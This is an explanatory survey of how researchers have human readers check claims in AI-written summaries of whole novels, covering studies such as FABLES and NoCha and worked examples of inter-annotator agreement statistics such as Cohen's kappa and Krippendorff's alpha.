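# Agreement and cost when human readers check claims in AI-written summaries of whole books

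## How does a person check a summary against a whole book?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write a smooth summary of a novel, but parts of the plot may be wrong, and nobody can tell which parts without knowing the novel. Researchers who study these errors therefore split the summary into single statements and ask people who have read the book to judge each one. In the main example so far, *FABLES* (Faithfulness Annotations for Book-Length Summarization), Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) collected verdicts from 14 readers on 3,158 statements about 26 books.

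### Faithfulness and coherence

These readers judge faithfulness, meaning whether the book supports what the summary states. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), a set of guidelines for the human evaluation of long summaries, defines a factual error as a statement that contradicts the source, or one that the source does not directly state, heavily imply or logically entail. A statement can therefore be an error even if no passage contradicts it. The grading instructions in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), which covers summaries of novels, explicitly allow paraphrase and sensible inference.

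The phrase "heavily imply" leaves room for judgment. In one FABLES summary, a character stirs up tensions with a palace server. The reader rejected this claim, saying that the scene shows only another character being protective and that nobody could infer tension from it, but a different reader might have.

Claims that depend on facts from outside the book are also hard to label. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) has a separate label for sentences that an annotator can verify only by adding outside knowledge to the document, but FABLES does not. In the sample entry that Kim and colleagues publish with the data, a summary presents the novel *Wildfire* as the first in its series. The reader marked this as false, noting that the book does not give this information but that *Wildfire* is the second. The label fits the definition because the book does not support the claim, although the reader's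 reason came from outside the book. If the summary had correctly called *Wildfire* the second book, the choice would have been harder, because the claim would have been true but still not supported by the book.

Coherence is separate from faithfulness, and a person can judge it without opening the book. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked four annotators to read GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books, mark every confusing passage and write a question about it. This took roughly 30 minutes per summary. One annotator asked how a mother and son could marry, because the summary said a man married his brother to a woman who was apparently their mother. But a summary that consistently names the wrong murderer would pass this check. Chang and colleagues did not assess faithfulness because the books were too long. *BookSum* (2021), a collection of literary texts with human-written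 summaries, also largely left it aside. Its judges scored fluency and coherence for whole books but factuality only for paragraphs, because chapters and books were "prohibitively long".

### From summary to claims

One sentence in the model Mixtral's summary of Rebecca Ross's fantasy novel *Divine Rivals* contains several claims: Iris wants to write about significant issues, and Roman shares a complicated background with her, excels at storytelling and faces pressure from his father to join the family business. A reader who must give that sentence a single label has to decide how much one wrong claim counts against the rest.

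To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 break each summary into claims. One claim was "Roman Kitt is under pressure from his father to join the family business." The reader marked it unfaithful, explaining that the father bribes people so that Roman can have his dream job.

The instructions to GPT-4 required each claim to make sense without the rest of the summary, so characters appear by name and not as "he" or "she". Each claim could be at most two sentences long and had to include its time, place and cause where possible. GPT-4 produced about 24 claims per summary.

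Extraction by a model could introduce errors, so the researchers traced 100 randomly chosen claims back to their summaries and found nothing added or distorted. They also compared 20 summaries with their claim lists and found that 3.8% of the 371 sentences had no corresponding claim. Most of these were generic remarks about intrigue and danger. The claim list for the Mixtral summary of *Divine Rivals* includes the bare phrase "Dacre, the god of the Underlings", which gives a reader nothing to check. It also leaves out the summary's remark about Roman's and Iris's shared background, and any error in a remark dropped this way goes uncounted.

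A claim can also contain more than one fact, and only some of them may be right. In another summary in the dataset, a woman's abusive ex-boyfriend becomes a murder suspect because the killings are meticulous. He does become a suspect, but the reader pointed out that the reason is his abuse of her.

### The FABLES procedure

Kim and colleagues recruited readers before choosing the books. They searched Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, for people who reported having read at least one English-language book published in 2023 or 2024. They selected 14 native English speakers and bought electronic copies of 26 books that these readers listed, mostly romance, fantasy and thrillers. The books averaged about 121,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the longest, *Fourth Wing*, was twice as long as the average. The selection departed slightly from the plan, since two of the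 novels were published before 2023 and *The Wager* is nonfiction.

In February 2024 the team generated five summaries of each book, with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Mixtral and Claude 3 Opus. Each model summarized the book in chunks and then merged neighbouring summaries in pairs until one remained. GPT-4 then extracted the claims.

Each reader worked through all five summaries of a book in random order, which took around eleven hours. The screen showed the list of claims on the left and the full text of the book on the right, with a keyword search. Clicking a claim opened a window where the reader chose a label, wrote a reason and pasted in quotations from the book as evidence. After each summary, the reader also commented on the claims as a whole, for example on missing events or a muddled order. The instructions said that readers should have read the entire book closely before starting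 and that most claims should not require re-reading, so readers labelled claims first from memory and could use the text to confirm them.

The readers had four labels to choose from, and used them very unevenly:

| Label | Meaning | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The claim accurately reflects the book | 2,422 | 76.7% |
| Unfaithful | The claim misrepresents the book | 248 | 7.9% |
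| Partial support | The book bears out part of the claim | 417 | 13.2% |
| Can't verify | The reader could not determine the answer | 71 | 2.2% |

Partially supported claims outnumber unfaithful ones. Anyone who reduces the four labels to "true" and "false" will find that 8% of claims are faulty if partially supported claims count as true, and 21% if they count as false. When Kim and colleagues tested whether models could do the labelling, they left out both the partially supported and the unverifiable claims because these labels are more subjective.

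Readers supplied quotations for all but 107 claims, though some found this the hardest part of the job. One could say at once whether a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism", but struggled to find a passage that proved it. Many of the quotations also give too little context, with pronouns in place of names, so someone who has not read the book cannot use them to check the reader's judgment.

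### Why new books, and why people who had finished them

Searching the text cannot replace reading the book, because many errors have no single passage that exposes them. One claim about the thriller *Yellowface* was that a dead writer's mother confronts the woman who sold the writer's manuscript. The reader answered that she never does, which a person can only know from knowing the whole novel. Kim and colleagues examined 205 of the unfaithful claims and found that about half required this kind of indirect reasoning or combining several pieces of evidence, while 37% required only one step from the text.

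Paying people to read 26 novels to produce the labels would have taken too much time and money. Using famous books would reduce the reading, since many people have already read them, but it introduces contamination, because the model has seen the books, or text about them, during training. *Speak, Memory* (2023) tested models on passages from 571 works of fiction and found that GPT-4 had memorized many popular ones, and that models did better at tasks such as dating a book when they had memorized it. When Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the opening words of several reference summaries from BookSum, the model completed them.

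More recent models show the same problem. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarize 25 classics, once from the full text and once from only the title and author. Summaries made from the text scored better on average, but those made from memory scored better in most comparisons for *Ulysses* and in some for *The Count of Monte Cristo*. The same two models judged the summaries on completeness, so the experiment does not measure faithfulness. It does show that a model can write a detailed summary of a well-known novel without being given the text.

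A reader can label claims about *Dracula* just as correctly as claims about a new thriller, but the results for *Dracula* are harder to interpret. A high share of faithful claims could reflect study guides in the training data rather than the text the model received. Chang and colleagues advise researchers to collect newly published books for later models. A novel from 2023, for example, could already be in the training data of a model trained in 2026.

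### One label per summary, or one per claim?

Before FABLES, researchers seldom asked people to check long summaries. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers from June 2018 to September 2022 that had tested models on summaries averaging 150 words or more. In 73% of them, no person had evaluated a long summary, because 101 papers had no human evaluation and 17 had it only for short summaries. The source documents were mostly a few thousand words long, a small fraction of the length of a novel. Since 2023, people have checked summaries of novels. For *LongNovel* (2026), two annotators validated 204 summaries by comparing a flawed version and a sound one with the source text.

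Of the 44 surveyed papers that had people evaluate long summaries, 37 asked them to judge the summary as a whole. Such a judgment ought to follow a strict rule, under which one unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human labels follow this rule. They had five language models label every sentence in four collections of summaries, then scored each summary by the minimum and by the average of its sentence labels. A summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence scores 0 by the minimum, which follows the strict rule, and 0.67 by the average. If annotators apply the strict rule and the models are accurate enough on single sentences, the minimum should track the human label more closely than the average does. The average tracked it more closely for all five models in two collections, and for three of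 the five in the other two.

One weakness of the test is that none of its documents was a book. Another is that no annotator judged the summaries in HaluEval, one of the two clearest collections. Its makers counted the original summaries as faithful and had ChatGPT write the unfaithful ones. The compilers also produced some labels in the other collections by applying a strict rule to more detailed annotations.

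The manual checks are more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues read the sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled "faithful". Between 50% and 89% of these sentences, depending on the collection, were unfaithful. They then took sentences that people had labelled individually and split them into smaller claims. The average again did better than the minimum in all ten comparisons. One sentence had passed as faithful although it cited Resolution 20-0386 where the source has 21-0386.

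This is a reason to label individual claims, because the reader then never has to decide how many errors a summary may contain. The researcher combines the labels afterwards, using a rule that others can see and change. The strict rule would be of little use for books anyway. No more than five of the 130 summaries in FABLES had only faithful claims, so nearly all would count as unfaithful, and the gap between Claude 3 Opus, with 91% of its claims faithful, and Mixtral, with 69%, would almost disappear. The result for single sentences also raises a concern about FABLES, whose claims can run to two sentences. A reader may let a small error pass in a long claim, although the "partial support" label can be used to record it.

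Annotators' scores are also closer together when they judge smaller parts of a summary. Krishna and colleagues compared ratings of whole summaries of short stories with scores averaged from judgments of single clauses. The typical spread between annotators was 18.5 points on a 100-point scale for the whole-summary ratings and 6.8 for the clause-based scores. Averaging may explain part of the drop, because individual differences tend to cancel out over many judgments.

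### Agreement and accuracy

Two readers agree when they give the same label to the same claim, but that label may still be wrong about the book. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, James (2026) describes agreement as an indicator of reliability "rather than an absolute measure of annotation quality". *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) also treats the validity of labels as a separate question with its own tests.

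Two readers who both remember Roman Kitt's father as rich and overbearing, but forget the bribes, might both accept the claim about Roman Kitt and both be wrong. If only one of them accepted it, we would know there was a problem but not which reader was right. When Kim and colleagues had a second reader label 115 claims, the two labels matched in 91.3% of cases, which measures agreement rather than accuracy. Measuring accuracy would have required an answer key, and for a new novel the only key is the text itself, which someone would have to go back and search.

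## How is agreement between two readers measured?

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of claims that two readers of the same novel label the same way when working independently. Kim and colleagues reported raw agreement of 91.3%. This measure is easy to explain, but when most claims in a summary are true, it can be high even if the readers are bad at spotting the false ones.

### Why raw agreement misleads

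If two readers who haven't opened the book each label 90% of the claims "true" at random, both say "true" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of claims and both say "false" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of agreement measures, gives a similar example in which 95% of items get one label. Chance alone produces 90.5% agreement there, so two annotators who agree on 90% of items do slightly worse than chance.

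Chance agreement also depends on the number of labels. Two readers who choose at random among equally likely labels agree half the time with two labels and a quarter of the time with four. Agreement of 80% on the four FABLES labels is therefore harder to reach by chance than 80% on "true" and "false".

Medical researchers have had the same problem. *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes an audit in which Barrett and colleagues (1990) had a panel judge whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on 60% to 82.5% of cases. If each member had called a random 80% of the operations appropriate, pairs would have agreed on 68% by chance. Barrett and colleagues did not report how often the panel used each label, so nobody could tell how much better than chance the agreement was.

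### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient that corrects for chance. To see how it works, take an invented example in which readers A and B label 100 claims:

| | B: true | B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: true | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| A: false | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where κ is kappa, pₒ is raw agreement (the "o" stands for "observed") and pₑ is chance agreement (the "e" stands for "expected"). Raw agreement comes from the two cells where the labels match: pₒ = (80 + 8) / 100 = 0.88.

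Chance agreement comes from the totals. A says "true" on 85% of claims and B on 87%. If their labels had nothing to do with each other, both would say "true" on 0.85 × 0.87 = 0.7395 of the claims and both would say "false" on 0.15 × 0.13 = 0.0195. Adding these gives pₑ = 0.759, so

κ = (0.88 − 0.759) / (1 − 0.759) = 0.121 / 0.241 ≈ 0.50.

The denominator, 0.241, is the largest amount by which two readers' agreement could exceed chance, given this level of chance agreement. A and B exceeded chance by 0.121, about half the maximum. Kappa is 1 if the readers agree on everything, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often.

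With more labels, chance agreement is the sum of one product for each label. Cohen's own example had three labels and used data from 200 pairs of parents. Each parent chose the personality description that best fitted their oldest child. The two parents agreed in 70% of cases, chance agreement was 41%, and kappa was 0.49. This kappa is almost the same as in the invented example, although raw agreement was 18 points lower.

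The chance agreement of 0.759 is only a baseline, the agreement we would see if A's labels gave no information about B's. It does not mean that A and B guessed on 76 of the 100 claims, since a reader who remembers the plot is hardly guessing. Artstein and Poesio note that critics have attacked the assumption that the two readers' labels are independent, but Scott's pi and the other coefficients below rely on it too.

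The readers also have to work separately. Artstein and Poesio point out that if readers discuss difficult claims or settle them by vote, the labels can no longer show whether another reader would have reached the same result.

### Agreement on each label

Kappa combines agreement on true claims with agreement on false ones. To separate them, a researcher can compute agreement for one label at a time: twice the number of claims to which both readers gave the label, divided by the sum of the two readers' counts for it. In the example:

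- for "true", 2 × 80 / (85 + 87) = 0.93
- for "false", 2 × 8 / (15 + 13) = 0.57

When one reader calls a claim true, the other usually agrees, but when one calls a claim false, the other agrees only a little more than half the time. The second figure is more useful for learning which errors a model makes, but the raw agreement of 0.88 doesn't show it. Warrens (2014) shows in *New Interpretations of Cohen's Kappa* that raw agreement is a weighted average of the agreement on each label, with more weight given to common labels. Here "true" has a weight of 0.86 and "false" only 0.14. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* recommends reporting agreement separately for each label because agreement on negative test results can obscure agreement on the rarer positive ones.

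The same formula, called F1, is a standard score for classification programs. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a comparison of agreement measures, objects that it leaves out the cases in which both raters say "no". Here, the 80 claims that both readers called true do not affect the 0.57. This is an advantage when studying errors, provided that the corresponding figure for "true" is reported too.

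Neither figure is corrected for chance. Readers who labelled at random with the same frequencies as A and B would score about 0.86 on "true" and 0.14 on "false", so 0.93 is only 0.07 above chance, while 0.57 is 0.43 above it. Applying Cohen's correction to either figure gives 0.50 again. With only two labels, therefore, one cannot tell from kappa that the readers agree much more often on true claims than on false ones.

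### Other coefficients: pi, Fleiss's kappa and alpha

Scott's pi, which is older than kappa, uses the same formula but computes chance agreement from the two readers' pooled labels. In the example, 172 of the 200 labels are "true", or 86%. Chance agreement is 0.86² + 0.14² = 0.7592, and pi is 0.502, the same as kappa to three decimals.

The two coefficients differ more when one reader is much stricter than the other. Suppose A calls 40 of 100 claims false and B calls only 10 false, all of them among A's 40. They agree on 70 claims. Chance agreement is 0.58 for kappa and 0.625 for pi, so kappa is 0.29 and pi is 0.20. Kappa is higher because its chance agreement accounts for A being stricter than B. With two labels, the gap in chance agreement is half the square of the difference between the readers' shares of "false", which is 0.3² / 2 = 0.045 here and 0.02² / 2 = 0.0002 in the first example.

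Artstein and Poesio argue that researchers should choose between kappa and pi or alpha according to purpose. If an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst both recommend the same share, their agreement is more convincing than that of two optimists, and kappa is higher for such agreement. But researchers usually compare two annotators on a small sample to judge a much larger set that only one person has labelled. Here Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or alpha, because any difference in strictness between the annotators then affects the results.

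Their argument applies to FABLES, where most claims have one label. In the example, 40% of the claims would have counted as false if the strict reader had checked the book alone, but only 10% if the lenient reader had. In practice, though, the choice of coefficient rarely makes much difference. In an experiment with 18 annotators, Artstein and Poesio compared alpha with a version that used each person's own label frequencies, and the values never differed beyond the third decimal.

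Pi also has a practical advantage if different pairs of people read different books. To compute one kappa for all the books, a researcher has to decide who counts as A and who as B in each pair, and this arbitrary choice can change the result. If A and B swapped names on half of the claims in the strict-and-lenient example, including half of the disputed ones, kappa would fall from 0.29 to 0.20, while pi would stay at 0.20.

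An even simpler coefficient, S, assumes that readers labeling at random would use each label equally often, so chance agreement is one divided by the number of labels. S is 0.76 for the 100 claims, far above kappa, because it doesn't account for how common "true" is. A researcher could also raise S by adding labels that nobody uses.

#### Three or more readers

Fleiss's kappa extends the calculation to more than two readers. Despite its name, it is a version of Scott's pi, because it pools everyone's labels. Artstein and Poesio trace much confusion in the literature to this mismatch. If a paper reports "kappa" for three annotators, the statistic may well be Fleiss's.

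To calculate Fleiss's kappa, the researcher first finds the share of reader pairs that agree on each claim. Suppose a third reader, C, labels the same 100 claims, and all three readers agree on 83 and split two to one on the other 17. On a split claim, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the claim counts as one third. Observed agreement is (83 + 17/3) / 100 = 0.887. If 45 of the 300 labels are "false", chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and Fleiss's kappa is 0.56.

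A single figure for the group can hide differences between pairs. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, two raters and a senior rater made 1,170 decisions about the reasons for patients' catheters. Cohen's kappa with the senior rater was 0.630 for one and 0.707 for the other, but Fleiss's kappa for all three was 0.611. This suggests the first two agreed less with each other than either did with the senior rater.

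#### Missing labels

Fleiss's kappa requires the same number of labels for every claim. Book studies may not have this, because a reader may skip claims or drop out, and some books may have more readers than others. Krippendorff's alpha allows for such gaps. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance.

Suppose a study has 60 claims, of which 20 have three labels, 30 have two and 10 have one. The 10 with a single label drop out, because there is nothing to compare them with. The others have 120 labels between them, and each claim counts in proportion to its number of labels. If 3 of the claims with three labels are split, two of the three pairs disagree on each. If the readers also disagree on 4 of the claims with two labels, then

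Dₒ = (3 × 3 × 2/3 + 4 × 2 × 1) / 120 = 14 / 120 ≈ 0.117.

Dₑ is the probability that two of the 120 labels, drawn at random without replacement, differ. If 18 of the labels are "false" and 102 are "true", Dₑ is 2 × 18 × 102 / (120 × 119) ≈ 0.257. Alpha is then about 0.55.

Drawing the second label without putting the first back corrects for small samples. When every claim has two labels, this is the only difference between alpha and pi, and it is tiny. For the original 100 claims, alpha is 0.504. Alpha can't be calculated for a study in which every claim has only one label, because all the claims would be dropped.

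| Coefficient | Basis for chance agreement | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each reader's own label frequencies | One from each of two readers |
| Scott's pi | Both readers' labels pooled | Two per claim |
| Fleiss's kappa | All readers' labels pooled | The same number for every claim |
| Krippendorff's alpha | All labels on claims with at least two, with a correction for small samples | Two or more per claim; the number can vary |

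### Ordered labels

All the calculations so far count every disagreement equally. But if one reader chooses "faithful" and the other "partial support", they are closer than if the other had chosen "unfaithful". To show how a coefficient can reflect this, the next table divides the "false" labels of the original example into "partial support" and "unfaithful":

| | B: faithful | B: partial support | B: unfaithful | Total |
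|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: faithful | 80 | 4 | 1 | 85 |
| A: partial support | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| A: unfaithful | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 87 | 7 | 6 | 100 |

Ordinary kappa for these three labels is 0.44. Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, gives each kind of disagreement a weight. A natural choice is 1 for "faithful" against "unfaithful" and 0.5 for either of them against "partial support". The readers have the larger disagreement on two claims and the smaller on twelve, so the observed disagreement is (2 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.08. Applying the same weights to the disagreements expected by chance gives 0.177. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.08 / 0.177 ≈ 0.55.

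The weights reflect a judgment about how serious each disagreement is. If a step of one label counted as 0.25 instead of 0.5, weighted kappa would be 0.64. "Partial support" can cover a trivial slip or a mistake about why someone became a murder suspect, and no single weight suits both. Researchers can also use weights with alpha, but Artstein and Poesio warn that the result is harder to interpret because different weights produce different values from the same labels. A study that uses weighted kappa should therefore report its weights, and preferably the unweighted value too.

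FABLES's remaining label, "can't verify", does not fit in this order. The other three labels describe how well the book supports a claim, but a claim that a reader could not verify may be entirely faithful or entirely wrong. Putting "can't verify" in the middle would count a reader who does not know as nearly agreeing with one who found half the claim correct.

One solution is to keep all four labels and use ordinary kappa, which doesn't require the labels to have an order. Another is to treat "can't verify" as a missing label, but this removes some disagreements from the calculation. If the example had five more claims that A called faithful and B could not verify, raw agreement would be 82% (86 of 105) with those claims included and 86% (86 of 100) without them. A study that leaves such claims out should report how many there were.

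### Merging labels

Many studies collect several labels and then reduce them to "true" and "false". The three-label table shows how much depends on the way they do it:

| Treatment of "partial support" | Claims | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept as a separate label | 100 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Merged with "unfaithful" | 100 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Merged with "faithful" | 100 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
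| Claims dropped if either reader chose it | 86 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Merging labels can never lower raw agreement, because it removes some disagreements and creates no new ones. It can lower kappa, because it also raises chance agreement. If "faithful" and "unfaithful" were merged, so that the readers were compared only on which claims they marked as partly supported, kappa would be 0.19.

Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proves that with three or more labels, except in trivial cases, there are always two labels that raise kappa when merged and two that lower it. In Cohen's table of parents, which Warrens uses as an illustration, kappa changes from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.52 or 0.56, depending on which two personality descriptions are combined.

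Merging two labels raises kappa if readers confuse those labels more often, relative to chance, than they confuse labels in general. In the three-label table, the readers disagree 14 times, compared with about 25 times expected by chance, a ratio of 0.56. In two of those disagreements, one reader chose "partial support" and the other "unfaithful". About one such disagreement is expected by chance, so merging these labels raises kappa. The readers also split twice between "faithful" and "unfaithful", but about ten such disagreements are expected by chance, so merging those labels lowers kappa.

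Four labels, as in FABLES, can be reduced to two in seven ways. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's kappa is a weighted average*, works through all seven for a survey that recorded the religion of 2,574 people at age 16 and again in 2004. Kappa was 0.67 with four categories and ranged from 0.36 to 0.86 with two. The original kappa is always a weighted average of the kappas from mergers of the same type, so if some of those are lower than the original, others must be higher.

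When labels are ordered, it makes sense to merge only neighbouring ones. *Cohen's Linearly Weighted Kappa is a Weighted Average of 2×2 Kappas* (Warrens, 2011) shows that weighted kappa with evenly spaced weights is a weighted average of the kappas from merging the labels into two groups in this way. In the example, the weighted kappa of 0.55 lies between 0.50, where partial support counts as false, and 0.65, where it counts as true. Researchers can therefore use weighted kappa instead of choosing between the two.

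If the study needs a single list of true and false claims, however, someone has to decide whether to merge partly wrong claims with the true ones or the false ones. Warrens cautions against merging labels on statistical grounds alone, because the new labels may be more reliable but make less sense. The choice should depend on whether a partly wrong claim counts as an error for the study's purpose, even if that gives the lower kappa.

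Dropping the partly supported claims, as Kim and colleagues did when they tested models as labellers, gives the highest kappa in the table because it removes 12 of the 14 disagreements. The resulting kappa covers only the claims that both readers found clear-cut, so it does not reflect their disagreements about what counts as partial support.

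## What did studies with two readers per book find?

Some researchers measured agreement about long summaries by asking two people whether single claims were true. Others asked which of two summaries was better, or whether a whole summary contained an error. Among people who knew the whole text, raw agreement ranged from just under 80% to 97%, but these figures can't be ranked directly because the tasks were so different.

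### Claims from AI summaries

For two of the 26 books in FABLES, Kim and colleagues hired an additional annotator who had also read them. Two annotators checked 115 claims, less than 4% of the dataset. FABLES has about 121 claims per book, so these are probably about half the claims about the two books.

The two readers gave the same label to 105 of 115 claims (91.30%), and Cohen's kappa was 0.621. Both figures depend on ten disagreements, which Kim and colleagues do not describe. In some of them, one reader may have chosen "faithful" and the other "partial support". The researchers also do not say whether they calculated kappa from all four labels or merged some first.

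Raw agreement of 0.913 and a kappa of 0.621 imply chance agreement of about 0.77. If two readers used the four labels in the same proportions as readers did in the whole dataset, chance agreement would be only 0.61. Either the two books had more faithful claims than most, or Kim and colleagues reduced the number of labels.

### The same reader, hours later

Kim and colleagues also tested whether each reader labelled equivalent claims the same way. Summaries of a book by different models often contained such claims, so the researchers picked five books at random and compared the first summary each reader had labelled with the last. Of the 127 claims in the first summaries, 46 had a counterpart with the same meaning in the last one, and the reader had given both versions the same label every time.

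The readers had labelled three other summaries in between, so this is good evidence that they did not choose labels carelessly. It also supports the comparison between models, because a reader who grew stricter over eleven hours of work would have judged the later summaries more harshly.

Having the same reader label a claim twice can't show whether the label is correct or whether another reader would have chosen it. A reader who misremembers the plot will make the same mistake twice, and may also remember the earlier label and repeat it.

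The 46 claims were also probably easier than average. Two models are more likely to mention the same real plot point than to invent the same false one, so most of these claims may have been faithful. Kim and colleagues do not report how many were unfaithful. If almost none were, a reader who accepted nearly every claim would have passed the test.

Some matches were also loose. In GPT-4's summary of *Wildfire*, Aurora suffers because of her father's disinterest and her parents' failed marriage. In Claude's, she struggles with her father's lack of attention and affection. Kim and colleagues treat these claims as equivalent, although only GPT-4's mentions the marriage. If the book did not support that detail, a careful reader should have given the two claims different labels.

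Finally, 46 repeated claims is a small sample. A reader who changed the label on 5% of repeated claims would still have no mismatches in 46 of them about one time in ten.

### Pairs of true and false claims

Readers in FABLES judged what the models had written, but Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, had readers write most of the claims themselves. Their dataset, NoCha ("A Novel Challenge"), tests whether language models can check claims about an entire book. It contains 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, all but four of them recent.

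For each pair, a reader first wrote a true statement about the book and then a false one about the same event or character. The two had to contradict each other. The guidelines' example of a good false claim is that Martha marries an art broker despite her romantic ties with another man, Patrick. She does marry the art broker, but before the romance with Patrick begins. Readers could not swap in a random name, because that would make the error too easy to spot.

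In about 30% of the pairs, a model wrote one claim and the reader wrote its counterpart. Some of the model-written claims came from FABLES. Readers also explained what was wrong with each false claim.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly. A model that calls everything true would label half of the claims correctly but get no credit for any pair. Pairing also makes quality control easier, since a researcher who sees the two claims together can tell if they are too similar or if the difference is a matter of opinion. Two of the researchers checked every claim at least three times and asked the readers about anything unclear.

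The claims are clearly worded, but many are hard to check. Readers judged how much text was needed to verify 121 of the pairs. One or two sentences were enough for 12%, and a longer passage was enough for 40%. The other 48% required information from different parts of the book.

To test the labels, Karpinska and colleagues found one new reader for each of six books. All but one had already written claims about other books for the dataset. The other was a volunteer who read the book for this test and labelled the claims right after finishing it. The new readers agreed with the original labels on 148 of 152 claims (97.4%), with a reported Krippendorff's alpha of 0.960.

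Karpinska and colleagues looked into two disputed pairs. One concerned whether a couple had been engaged for two years or three. They had been together for three years but engaged for two, a detail the book mentions only once, and the new reader got it wrong. In the other pair, about *The Great Gatsby*, the original reader had confused the book with a film version. The researchers then rechecked all their claims about classic novels. The recent books had no film versions that could cause the same confusion.

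A reader who mixes up the true and false claims in a pair gets both labels wrong, so two disputed pairs would account for all four mismatches. In the *Gatsby* pair, the mistake was in the answer key. If the new reader was right about both claims, the new readers' accuracy was 150 out of 152, or 98.7%, rather than the 97.4% that Karpinska and colleagues treat as human accuracy.

#### Conflicting figures

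The preprint of the NoCha paper contains several figures that do not fit together:

- The main text gives 152 claims. The appendix gives 128 claims but also 76 pairs, which would make 152.
- The main text puts human accuracy at 97.4%, which is 148 of 152. The appendix also gives 96.9%, which would be 124 of 128.
- The appendix reports agreement on 72 of 76 pairs, which would leave four disputed pairs, but describes only two. With two, the readers would have agreed on 74.

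One possible explanation is that the researchers extended the check from 64 pairs to 76 and did not update all the numbers.

The reported alpha of 0.960 is also slightly off. Two labels for each of 152 claims make 304 labels, about half of them "false". The observed disagreement is 4 / 152 = 0.0263, and the disagreement expected by chance is 2 × 152 × 152 / (304 × 303) = 0.5017, so alpha is 1 − 0.0263 / 0.5017 = 0.948. With 128 claims, it would be 0.938. Averaging separate alphas for the six books might produce 0.960, but the researchers do not mention doing so.

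The abstract that Karpinska and colleagues published with the conference version has no agreement figures, so it remains unclear how many claims the new readers labelled, how many pairs were in dispute and how the researchers calculated alpha. The discrepancies are small, however. Raw agreement is about 97% and alpha is at least 0.94, whichever count is used.

### Judgments of whole summaries

In the largest study with two readers per book, the readers rated whole summaries rather than single claims. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize novels. They tested the models on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads and assigned two people to read each one. Each reader wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and the other reader's from 1 to 7. The two readers agreed nearly 80% of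 the time on the relative quality of the models' summaries.

If ties are left out, two people who chose the better summary at random would agree half the time, so 80% agreement is 0.6 of the way from chance to perfect agreement. That is close to the kappa in FABLES, but the two numbers measure different things, because a preference depends on taste as well as on knowledge of the book. Two readers who both remember the plot perfectly can disagree because one cares most about coverage and the other about coherence.

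Readers can also agree on a preference without checking any facts. Wu and colleagues print two model summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. One describes the main events of his presidency in order. The other jumps from his doubts about politics to a woman named Laura with breast cancer, and then to oil supplies in the Middle East. Most readers would prefer the orderly summary, even if some of its statements were wrong.

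*LongNovel* comes closer to measuring faithfulness. It tests whether models can detect errors in summaries of long stretches of fiction, about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens each, from 29 Chinese novels and the English books in BookSum. A model wrote each summary by condensing human-written summaries of the chapters.

The researchers obtained flawed summaries in two ways. In one, models rewrote summaries based on the human ones and inserted errors of specified types. In the other, models summarized the text themselves, and three other models decided whether those summaries contained errors. Of the 300 flawed summaries in the test set, 156 contain deliberately inserted errors.

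Two language-processing researchers then checked 204 of the test summaries, with no time limit. They saw each flawed summary next to a sound one, along with the source text. They had to decide whether each summary contained errors, mark the faulty sentences and explain the problem. Their agreement on whether a summary contained errors was 0.902.

The researchers do not state whether 0.902 is raw agreement or kappa, and the arithmetic fits both. If it is raw agreement, the two annotators disagreed on 20 of the 204 summaries. Half of the summaries were flawed, so chance agreement was about 0.5, and kappa would be about 0.80. If 0.902 is kappa, the annotators disagreed on only 10 summaries. Kappa seems more likely, because the researchers go on to "further break down" kappa by type of error.

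| Type of error | Number of cases | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 22 | 1.000 |
| Wrong relationship between characters | 14 | 1.000 |
| Invented event | 37 | 1.000 |
| Wrong cause | 23 | 1.000 |
| Wrong person, place or organization | 44 | 0.954 |
| Misreported event | 48 | 0.914 |
| Reversed meaning | 16 | 0.875 |
| Wrong order of events | 34 | 0.820 |

The annotators agreed least about the order of events. This makes sense because checking order means comparing passages that may be far apart, and novels do not always tell events in order. The perfect scores are less informative than they look because some are based on about 20 cases or fewer.

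Two people can agree that a summary is flawed but have noticed different errors in it. The breakdown by type can reveal this, while a single label for the whole summary would not. The high values for most types suggest that the annotators usually noticed the same kind of problem.

### People who saw only a passage

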